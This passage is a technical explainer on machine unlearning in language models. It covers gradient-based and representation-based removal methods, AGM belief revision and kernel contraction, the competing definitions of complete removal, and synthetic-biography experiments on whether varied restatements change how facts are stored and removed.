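# Whether beliefs learned from varied restatements resist unlearning and editing

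## How models learn facts and how facts are removed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Researchers are interested in it for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these models can learn private details, copyrighted passages and hazardous instructions from web text. Developers could delete that text and retrain from scratch, but this costs too much for large models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on cheaper methods.

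Most of that research takes the trained model as given and tries to improve the removal method. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, point out that the training text may matter too. A model can learn a fact from one sentence repeated many times, or from varied restatements, which state the fact in several different wordings or documents. A fact learned from varied restatements may be harder to remove than a passage memorized word for word. There are decent arguments for and against this, and following them takes some knowledge of how a model learns facts.

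### From text to weights

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next in the training text become more probable. The quantity that training lowers is the loss. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens and weights $w$ it is

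$$\ell(x,w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_w(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The loss is zero if the model gives every true next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of a true token approaches zero. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

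Pretraining is this procedure run on a corpus that often contains trillions of tokens. Finetuning continues it from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of texts. The loss usually stays the same for plain sentences, but for question-and-answer pairs researchers usually count only the answer tokens. Many unlearning experiments use finetuning to teach a model facts about invented people, so that researchers know every sentence the model could have learned those facts from. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 20 question-and-answer pairs, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 invented authors, and many later studies reuse it.

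Training on a fact gives the whole network a tendency to continue certain texts in certain ways, and creates no separate entry that someone could look up and delete. For example, the data of Wu and colleagues includes this sentence about two invented people: "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." When training reaches "Reid Perry has", it adjusts the weights to make "Richard" more likely to come next. When it reaches "as his", it adjusts them to make "father" more likely. Each adjustment changes a great many weights, and the next batch, about other people, changes many of the same weights again.

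Models store facts with some structure. A network processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes on a list of numbers for every token, called its activations or representation. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) summarizes earlier work that traced factual recall through these layers. Information relevant to a statement concentrates at its subject, its object and its last token. The subject matters most in the earlier layers, the object in the early to middle layers, and the last token from the middle layers onward. Some removal and editing methods use this pattern, but it doesn't identify a part of the network that holds one fact and nothing else.

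### Memorizing a sentence and knowing a fact

Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. For example, a model trained only on "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" has memorized the sentence verbatim if it supplies "father" when given the preceding words.

If the same model completes "The father of Reid Perry is" with "Richard Perry", the fact is extractable knowledge, meaning the model can give it in answer to a wording it never saw in training. Training on the original sentence made "Richard" more likely after "Reid Perry has", and "father" more likely after a string that already contained both names. It did not directly train the model to produce "Richard" after "The father of Reid Perry is", so a model can recite the sentence perfectly and still fail to name the father.

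Evaluations have to separate memory of a text's wording from knowledge of its content. MUSE, a set of unlearning tests that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes, scores exact reproduction of a text separately from answers to questions about its content. Maini and colleagues warn that finetuning on one phrasing of an answer may inflate its probability relative to other correct phrasings, so one of their main measures uses a paraphrase. Wu and colleagues score a fact by the probability that the model correctly completes a description that appears in neither the finetuning text nor the unlearning text. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which models gave inconsistent answers about facts when questions were reworded, which suggests that they had not learned the facts in a general form.

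The survey by Qiu and colleagues uses "extractable memorization" to mean content that a model can reproduce under specific prompting. Originally, the prompt had to be the exact words that came before that content in the training text. Despite the similar name, extractable memorization is much closer to verbatim memorization than to extractable knowledge.

"Belief" is a stricter term than either. Here, a model believes a fact if it states the fact, uses it in related tasks and maintains it when challenged. This usage implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

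### Forget set and retain set

Unlearning experiments divide knowledge into a forget set, which should be removed, and a retain set, which should be kept. In TOFU, the forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 invented authors, and the retain set covers the rest. If $S$ is all the finetuning data and $S_F$ is the forget set, the retain set is $S_R = S \setminus S_F$.

The retain set is needed because scrambling a model's weights would make it forget the name of Reid Perry's father, but also everything else it knows. Removal methods have an adjustable strength, and increasing it usually removes some of the knowledge meant to be kept. This is the retain–forget trade-off, and a comparison of methods or of training texts has to consider both how much the model forgets and how much it retains.

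Defining the forget set as a list of training texts works when the experimenter wrote all of them, but often fails outside the laboratory. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact may come from records nobody has identified, and that a convenient forget set can leave some of them out. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the forget set as a set of facts. Their removal algorithms use one or three newly written sentences per fact, none of which the model saw in training. Unlearning must then generalize too, since lowering the probability of one wording has to weaken the others as well.

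### Four ways to remove a fact

Xu and colleagues write the common core of most optimization-based methods as a weighted sum to minimize, here without an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights:

$$J(w) = \lambda_f\,L_f(w) + \lambda_r\,L_r(w).$$

$L_f$ decreases as the model forgets the forget set, $L_r$ decreases as it remembers the retain set, and the two $\lambda$'s set the relative weight of these terms.

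**Gradient ascent**, the simplest case ($\lambda_r = 0$), runs training backwards on the forget set. Let $L(S_F,w)$ be the loss $\ell$ averaged over all the texts in the forget set. Each step moves the weights in the direction that raises this average: $w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\nabla_w L(S_F,w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the model gives "father" a probability of 0.95, the loss on that token is about 0.05. The loss rises to 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001. It has no upper limit, so somebody has to choose when to stop. Wu and colleagues use the number of steps as the strength setting. Qiu and colleagues point out that much of any unlearning text has nothing to do with the target. Ascent on "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry" also makes "of" and "is" less likely in places where they are correct.

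**Gradient difference** adds the missing half. The program minimizes

$$L_{\text{diff}}(w) = -L(S_F,w) + L(S_R,w),$$

so each update raises the loss on facts to be removed and lowers it on facts to be kept. Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example, which keeps the cost in proportion to the size of the forget set. The retain term can only protect what its examples cover, directly or by generalization.

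**Task vectors** work by subtraction, an idea from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Start from the original weights $\theta_{\text{original}}$. Copy the model and train the copy on the unlearning text until it overfits, meaning that it fits those few sentences to excess. Call the result $\theta_{\text{overfit}}$. The difference between the two sets of weights is the task vector, a record of what learning those sentences harder does to the network. Then move the original model the opposite way:

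$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

The method moves the original weights in the opposite direction from overfitting, and $\alpha$ sets how far. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights don't change, and at $\alpha = 1$ they move exactly as far as overfitting moved them. The method uses no retain data. It assumes that reversing the change that strengthens a fact will weaken that fact and little else.

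**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** leaves the output probabilities out of the loss and goes for the activations inside the network. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wanted to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Before unlearning starts, the program draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 and keeps a frozen copy of the model. Write $M(t)$ for the activations at one chosen layer when the model processes token $t$. In the form that Atil and colleagues give, the forget loss is

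$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $D_F$ is the forget data and $c$ a scaling factor. Minimizing it drives the activations for every token of forget text toward the same meaningless vector, and the later layers then have little from which to compute an answer. The retain loss, over retain data $D_R$, holds other text in place by penalizing any drift from the frozen copy:

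$$L_R = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2.$$

The full loss is $L_F + \lambda L_R$. Li and colleagues compute it at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Forgetting* that the random direction has to stay fixed, because a new one at every step would push the activations along nearly perpendicular lines and leave them close to where they began. They also describe the intended effect as flooding the network with noise that obscures access to the knowledge, which is weaker than destroying it. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that their own method, RMU, may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it, since it changes only three layers.

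### Replacing a fact and implanting one

Model editing is a targeted weight change that replaces one stored fact with another, for example so that the model names a different person as Reid Perry's father. Unlearning only needs to remove the old fact.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a belief by finetuning a model on many different generated documents that all treat the belief as true. Because SDF deliberately restates the belief in varied ways, the models it produces are well suited to testing whether beliefs learned this way resist removal.

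### Two opposed predictions

Wu and colleagues set out two intuitions about what rewording does to later removal.

One view is that learning a fact from varied restatements makes it harder to remove. This view builds on Zhao and colleagues (2024), who found that training examples are harder to unlearn when they are more deeply memorized. If a model has learned who Reid Perry's father is from three sentences, an unlearning algorithm has three descriptions to suppress instead of one, and any it misses may still reveal the fact. If this view is right, a passage memorized word for word from one source should be easy to remove. Some of the difficulty might come from repetition rather than variety, though, because a fact stated in three wordings often appears three times as frequently in the training data.

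The opposite view draws on work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which suggests that rewording leads a model to store facts in a more organized way, so that it can use them to answer many kinds of question. If all three sentences about Reid Perry depend on one shared representation of who his father is, an algorithm that weakens this representation weakens every wording, including those absent from its unlearning text. A model that learned one sentence by rote may have no such shared representation, so lowering the probability of "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry" might barely affect "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father".

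The disagreement is about whether extra wordings give a model separate routes to a fact or merge into a single route. The effect of rewording also depends on which facts are reworded. Rewording only the forget set could make the facts in it harder to remove, while rewording only the retain set could protect the facts to be kept. If a developer rewords the whole training set, both effects occur together, and it is unclear from the argument alone which is larger.

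## What it would mean to remove a belief completely

To test whether one kind of belief is harder to remove than another, we first have to define removal. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed, in a field called belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs. The field's standard theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who introduced it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where a similar difficulty arises because repealing a rule achieves little if the remaining rules still imply it.

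### Giving up a belief in the AGM theory

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$. The set $K$ is a belief set if it contains all its logical consequences, or $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, where $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ is the set of all logical consequences of a set $A$. An agent who believes that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father then also believes that Reid's father is either Richard Perry or Charles Dickens, and infinitely many similar things. No real agent works all of this out, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took a belief set to contain what someone is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains.

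The theory has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence $p$ and its consequences: $K+p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$. Revision, $K*p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ without adding its negation, so an agent who contracts by "Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father" ends up with no opinion on whether he is. Contraction is the closest of the three to unlearning, and six basic postulates govern it.

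| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \div p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \div p)$ | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | If $p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K \div p)$ | Unless $p$ is a logical truth, it no longer follows from what the agent believes. |
| Inclusion | $K \div p \subseteq K$ | The agent gains no new beliefs. |
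| Vacuity | If $p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, then $K \div p = K$ | Giving up something the agent never believed changes nothing. |
| Extensionality | If $p \leftrightarrow q \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K \div p = K \div q$ | Giving up either of two equivalent sentences has the same result. |
| Recovery | $K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$ | Adding $p$ back restores everything the agent lost. |

Success makes this a demanding standard because the agent must stop asserting $p$ and its remaining beliefs must not imply $p$. Inclusion rules out the common shortcut of replacing one belief with another. If a model names some other man as Reid Perry's father after unlearning, the change counts as revision because the model has acquired a new belief.

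To build a contraction, take all the largest subsets of $K$ that do not imply $p$. These are the remainders, and adding any missing member of $K$ to one of them would bring $p$ back. A selection function $\gamma$ picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only the sentences that all of them share:

$$K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \perp p),$$

where $K \perp p$ is the set of remainders. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that an operation satisfies the six postulates exactly when somebody could build it in this way. The postulates therefore leave a lot open, since different selection functions give up different beliefs along with $p$.

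Gärdenfors proposed choosing which beliefs to give up by their epistemic entrenchment, a ranking in which $p \le q$ means that $p$ is at most as entrenched as $q$. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. A belief ranks high if it is useful in inquiry or deliberation, so a law of nature usually outranks a single fact. When the agent gives up $p$, it keeps a belief $q$ exactly when "$p$ or $q$" is strictly more entrenched than $p$, written $p < (p \vee q)$.

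In AGM, no belief except a logical truth resists removal, because Success applies to every other sentence, though some later theories let an agent refuse. Even if learning a belief from many restatements entrenches it, entrenchment affects how many other beliefs are removed with it, not whether it can be removed. The higher $p$ ranks, the fewer sentences of the form "$p$ or $q$" can rank strictly above it, so the more beliefs are removed along with $p$. The counterpart in a language model is the retain–forget trade-off.

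Contraction is also part of replacing a belief. According to the Levi identity,

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p,$$

an agent revises by first giving up the negation of the new belief and then adding the new belief. A model edit that gives Reid Perry a different father would, on this view, include a removal. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, also give the converse, the Harper identity: $K \div p = K \cap (K * \neg p)$. To give up $p$, imagine coming to believe the opposite and keep only the beliefs held both before and after. Researchers have since taken up rational revision in language models: *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of implanted facts, cites a 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues on what it should look like when somebody edits a model.

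### Wording should not matter

Extensionality is the postulate most relevant to varied restatements. "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry" express one belief, so giving up either must leave the agent in the same state. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, describes the matching postulate for revision as the principle that syntax is irrelevant. In an entrenchment ordering, if $p$ implies $q$, then $p \le q$, because an agent cannot give up $q$ and keep $p$. Equivalent sentences imply each other, so they are equally entrenched.

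Applied to unlearning, Extensionality implies that it should make no difference which wording of a fact the unlearning text uses, and that afterwards the model should be unable to complete any wording of it. Real models often fail this test. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper about how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", cites several studies in which paraphrased or translated questions brought back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. These failures don't refute Extensionality, because AGM describes rational belief change and, as Camargo notes, a real case that violates a postulate counts as irrational.

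A sentence can look like a rewording of a fact without being equivalent to it. "Reid Perry is Richard Perry's child" follows from "Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father", but it would also be true if Richard were Reid's mother. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) wrote 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from another, and their rule for this case deduces "child" from "father" but not the reverse. A training set of "paraphrases" may therefore mix restatements of a fact with sentences that only follow from it. Complete removal has to delete all the restatements but can leave some of the other sentences.

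### Why getting everything back is a problem

Recovery is the most disputed postulate. It is meant to prevent the needless loss of beliefs, and some everyday cases fit it well. Someone who stops believing there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds it seems to return to her earlier state of mind.

It holds in AGM because giving up $p$ never requires giving up the conditional "if $p$ then $q$". Suppose the agent believes $q$. Since $K$ contains all its own consequences, it also contains this conditional. If a remainder lacked the conditional, adding it would have to produce $p$, so the remainder would already imply $(p \to q) \to p$. That formula is logically equivalent to $p$, which a remainder can't imply. Every remainder therefore keeps the conditional, and adding $p$ back restores $q$.

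The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases in which Recovery gives the wrong result. In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only source for that is the novel.

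In the other case, someone believes that a man called George is a mass murderer, and hence a criminal. When she gives up the belief that he is a criminal, she also has to give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. But she keeps the conditional "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer". When she later learns that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, she has to conclude that he is a mass murderer.

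Unlearning researchers would recognize George's case as a failed removal. Suppose a model knows three facts about Reid Perry, $p$, $q$ and $r$, and a developer wants to remove them all. In AGM one could contract by "$p$ or $q$ or $r$", which removes each fact because each implies the disjunction. If the agent is then taught $p$ again, the disjunction follows from $p$, and Recovery restores $q$ and $r$, which nobody retaught. In a language model, the return of removed knowledge after a little further training is called relearning, and researchers take it as evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than gone. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing for it by finetuning the unlearned model and comparing it with a model that never saw the forget data. Any model will learn $p$ if someone teaches it $p$, so the sign of a failed removal is knowledge that comes back in the unlearned model but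 doesn't appear in the other one.

So a standard for unlearning should keep the other five postulates and drop Recovery, but this has proved hard to do for belief sets. One proposed substitute, Core-retainment, lets an agent give up $q$ only if $q$ contributes in some way to the fact that $K$ implies $p$. For belief sets it entails Recovery, although it looks weaker. Another proposal, severe withdrawal, avoids Recovery, but it implies that for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, there is at least one whose removal also removes the other. If a scholar could give up her belief about where her car is and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then giving up the belief about Shakespeare would also make her give up the one about her car. Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement for Recovery has won wide acceptance.

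### Lists of sentences

The trouble comes from closure, which fills $K$ with conditionals that the agent believes only because they follow from its other beliefs. A belief base leaves these out by listing only the sentences the agent explicitly holds, and the agent's other beliefs are derived from that list. Changes apply to the list, and a derived belief disappears once the list no longer implies it.

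An example adapted from Levi shows the difference. An agent believes that someone tossed a coin ($c$) and that it landed heads ($h$), where $h$ implies $c$. With a belief set, removing $c$ and putting it back restores $h$, so merely supposing that the coin was tossed settles how it landed. With the belief base $\{c, h\}$, removing $c$ means deleting $h$ as well, and putting $c$ back restores only $c$, because the base never contained "if $c$ then $h$", which would have brought $h$ back.

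Belief bases can also represent differences in how agents hold the same beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy ($p$) and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it ($q$). Abe's base is $\{p, q\}$. Bob's is $\{p, p \leftrightarrow q\}$, because he thinks Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. They would give the same answer to any question about $p$ and $q$. But if both then learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe will still expect Smith to vote for it, while Bob will expect her to vote against it.

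Similarly, two language models that learned the same facts from different texts might give identical answers before unlearning but lose different things during it. A belief base represents this difference directly, whereas a belief set can represent it only if the two agents are given different selection functions. Extensionality holds only in part for a belief base, because the result can depend heavily on how the sentences in the base are worded, though not on how the sentence to be given up is worded.

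Sven Ove Hansson's kernel contraction, from 1994, is a procedure for removing a belief from such a list. Fermé, Saez and Sanz restate his definitions. A $p$-kernel of a base $A$ is a set $B$ such that

- $B \subseteq A$,
- $B$ implies $p$, and
- no proper subset of $B$ implies $p$.

Each kernel is thus a minimal set of sentences that implies $p$. An incision function selects at least one sentence from every kernel, and the agent deletes all the selected sentences. Every kernel must lose a sentence because any kernel left whole would still imply $p$. After the deletion, the remaining sentences cannot imply $p$, because any set that implies $p$ contains a whole kernel.

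### Removing Reid Perry's father

Let $p$ be the fact that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father, and suppose that a belief base holds it in several ways. Three of its sentences are rewordings:

- $s_1$: Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father.
- $s_2$: The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry.
- $s_3$: Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father.

Another sentence, $j$, joins $p$ to a second fact $q$, that Richard is a banker: "Reid Perry's father, Richard Perry, is a banker."

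Finally, two facts can imply $p$ together when neither does alone. The invented family of Wu, Yadav and colleagues includes the fact that Quentin Perry is Richard Perry's child ($f_1$). Suppose Quentin is also Reid's brother ($f_2$). By one of their rules, a person whose brother is Richard's child is Richard's child too. If we treat that rule and the fact that Richard is a man as background that nobody may delete, $f_1$ and $f_2$ together imply $p$.

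| Belief base | Kernels for $p$ | Smallest deletion | Other facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $\{s_1\}$ | $s_1$ | none |
| $s_1, s_2, s_3$ | $\{s_1\}, \{s_2\}, \{s_3\}$ | all three | none |
| $j$ | $\{j\}$ | $j$ | $q$ |
| $j, q$ | $\{j\}$ | $j$ | none |
| $f_1, f_2$ | $\{f_1, f_2\}$ | $f_1$ or $f_2$ | whichever one goes |
| $s_1, s_2, s_3, f_1, f_2$ | $\{s_1\}, \{s_2\}, \{s_3\}, \{f_1, f_2\}$ | $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and one of $f_1, f_2$ | whichever one goes |

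Each rewording of $p$ must be deleted separately, so three wordings take three deletions instead of one. The extra deletions remove no other beliefs, because $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ have no content besides $p$.

Removing the joint sentence takes only one deletion but does more damage, because $j$ is also the only statement of Richard's job. If three documents each mentioned $p$ alongside a different fact, removing $p$ would remove all three of those facts too. The number of deleted sentences affects the damage only through the other facts they contain. In the fourth row of the table, $q$ also appears in a sentence of its own, so it survives the deletion of $j$. So in this model, restating the facts to be kept protects them, as long as the restatements don't mention $p$.

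We need something like entrenchment to choose between removing $f_1$ and removing $f_2$. If the base states $f_1$ in three wordings and $f_2$ in two, there are $3 \times 2 = 6$ kernels, one for each pairing. The smallest cut deletes both wordings of $f_2$. Deleting one wording of each fact would leave two kernels intact.

Unlearning researchers have arrived at nearly the same construction. Wu, Yadav and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned when nobody can deduce it from the remaining facts, and they search for minimal sets of facts to remove to achieve this. They found between 6 and 17 such sets for more than half of the facts about their invented family. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) choose which supporting facts to remove by weighting each one by the model's confidence in it. Facts with high confidence therefore tend to survive, much as entrenched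 beliefs do in AGM.

This analysis treats a language model as if it stored a list of sentences. Weights are not such a list, so this interpretation could be a poor one. The table applies as written if training keeps $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ separate, but if training merges them into one shared representation, the second row becomes the same as the first. We can't use belief-revision theory to determine which happens.

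To connect the theory to real networks, *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) represents networks with only binary inputs and outputs as belief sets, and models their training as a series of small AGM changes. But this representation describes a network's input–output behaviour, so two networks that behave alike would get the same belief sets even if they stored what they know differently. It therefore can't show whether a belief learned from many wordings is stored differently from one learned from a single wording, which is the difference at issue here.

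Exact contraction may also be unachievable in practice. In *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024) proved for a wide class of logics that if a logic can express infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, it has some AGM contractions that no program can compute. AGM and kernel contraction are more useful here as descriptions of what complete removal would achieve than as algorithms.

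### The rival standard

Many unlearning researchers use a different definition of complete removal, which refers to training data and makes no mention of beliefs. Let $D$ be the training data, $F \subseteq D$ the part to forget, and $R = D \setminus F$ the rest. Unlearning succeeds if the result is indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on $R$. Because training involves chance, the definition compares probability distributions over models. In the notation of Yoon and colleagues, exact unlearning requires

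$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, and $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of each. Exact equality is rarely attainable for large models, so most work asks only that some measure of distance between the distributions be at most a tolerance $\tau$. The measure may compare weights or behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, which would exclude much of what the literature calls unlearning. They classify gradient ascent as suppressing outputs and methods such as RMU as obfuscation, because neither has that aim.

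The two standards give different results when the fact can be inferred from what remains. If the training data contains $s_1$, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the forget set is $s_1$ alone, a model retrained without $s_1$ still learns that Quentin is Richard's child and Reid's brother. If it can combine these facts, it will still name Richard as Reid's father. This is a perfect result by the retraining standard, under which also suppressing $f_2$ would go too far, but a failure by the standard of contraction, because $p$ still follows. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives a real-world example in which a model "forgets" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

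Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still answer a "forgotten" question if a duplicate, a paraphrase or an independent source remains in the data, and they hold that a correctly unlearned model should then answer it too. They object to standards based on inference because somebody has to decide where inference stops. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? The training data determines what a retrained model would be like, but not where to draw this line.

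That argument is good when the complaint is about particular data, such as a set of articles whose publisher has withdrawn its licence, but much weaker when the complaint is about the information itself. If Reid Perry wants his father's identity kept private, he will object to a model revealing it even if the model worked it out from authorized sources. Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is a legitimate goal and ask only that people call it something else.

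The standards can also conflict in the other direction. Suppose a company trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model became better at mathematics in general. A model retrained without that data would lack the improvement, so the original model would have to lose it to match. Contraction is meant to make the smallest change that removes the target, so it would preserve the improvement unless that were the target.

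The gap narrows if one applies kernel contraction to the training data, which really is a list of sentences. This means finding every kernel (a minimal set of training sentences that implies $p$), putting at least one member of each into the forget set, and retraining on the rest. The retrained model then has no set of sentences from which it could validly infer $p$, and it meets the retraining standard by definition. For the Perry data, the forget set would be $s_1$ and either $f_1$ or $f_2$. Nobody can list the kernels for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

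Experiments on varied restatements mostly test something closer to contraction. Wu and colleagues set out to remove facts rather than particular training texts, so their forget set does not identify a subset $F$ of the training data to leave out when retraining.

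## Synthetic biographies: how rewording changes what a model can recall

The idea that training merges several wordings of a fact into one representation comes mainly from experiments that Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) describe in *Physics of Language Models*. They wanted to know whether a model that can say where Abraham Lincoln was born learned this from a biography or from seeing the same question during training. Nobody can rule out the second explanation for a model trained on web text, so they invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies.

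### The invented people

Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program drew the first five independently at random, so knowing Anya Briar Forger's university doesn't help predict her birth date. The sixth, work city, is always the city where the employer has its headquarters. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies, partly because using facts that don't follow from one another separates recall from reasoning.

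A biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and the program writes each sentence from one of about 50 templates. Anya's biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and the later sentences use "she". In the basic condition, every person has one biography and the attributes always appear in the same order. In other conditions, a person has up to five biographies with newly chosen templates, shuffled sentences, or both.

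The amount of training stayed the same. A model given one biography per person trained on each biography about 540 times, while a model given five versions trained on each version roughly 110 times. The extra versions therefore didn't increase how often the model trained on each person, which separates the effect of variety from that of repetition.

After pretraining, Allen-Zhu and Li finetuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but not on any questions about them. Only exact answers counted.

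| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorized its training text, where it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of questions correctly. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which came straight after the name in every biography and which the model got right 33% of the time. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes through the data did not solve the problem.

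Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, so "paraphrase" is a slightly misleading name for what made the difference. In many later experiments, each fact has its own sentence, so there is no order to shuffle. Rewording still helps, though the gain is smaller. When Wu and colleagues taught Llama2-7B each fact about the Perry family in three wordings instead of one, the average probability of a correct completion in an unseen wording rose from 0.47 to 0.68.

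A model can also recall facts that appeared in only one wording during training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for finetuning, a model trained on one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

### Finding an attribute at the name

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to see why variety helped. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, here a person's attributes, from a network's activations. They froze the network except for a small adjustment to how it represents input tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations.

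One set of probes was applied at six positions in a biography, each just before an attribute. In the model trained on one biography per person, probes at the earlier positions identified the employer only about 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common employer. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% immediately before the employer's name. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% from the first position, before the text had mentioned any attribute.

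The likely reason is that the model is trained only to predict the next token from everything before it. If the employer always comes after the birth date, birth city, university and major, the model can predict "Meta Platforms" from that combination and never has to connect it with Anya's name alone. A question about Anya contains her name but none of the other attributes. In shuffled biographies, the employer sometimes comes first, so the model has to predict it from the name alone.

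A second set of probes used text that contained only a person's name. Across the training conditions, the probes' accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. This suggests that a model can answer questions about an attribute to the extent that it links the attribute directly to the name.

How a model stores a fact can depend partly on how other facts in its training data are worded. Allen-Zhu and Li took a training set with one shuffled biography per person and added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed, and the probes found their attributes closer to their names. Adding text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. An unlearning experiment that rewords only the retain set may therefore also change how the model stores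 the forget set.

### One target, shared by every fact about a person

When a model stores Anya's birth city at the tokens of her name, an unlearning algorithm could target it there, however someone words the question. This fits the view that rewording the biographies makes removal easier.

But her university, major and employer are present at the same tokens. RMU, which drives the activations for the text to be forgotten toward a meaningless vector, might remove all these facts at once. That would be ideal if the goal were to make the model forget Anya entirely, but bad if it were to remove only her birth city.

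Each attribute is probed with its own linear classifier, so the attributes may lie along different directions in the same list of numbers. An unlearning algorithm might therefore be able to erase one attribute and leave the others intact, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not try to remove any.

Probes also show only that information is present, and a model may not use it. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what information models use. They finetuned four pretrained models on facts about which actors starred together in invented films, with several wordings of each fact. They then ran the original model, swapping in the finetuned weights only while it processed particular tokens. Swapping them in at both the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the finetuned model's accuracy, while swapping them in everywhere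 else recovered almost none.

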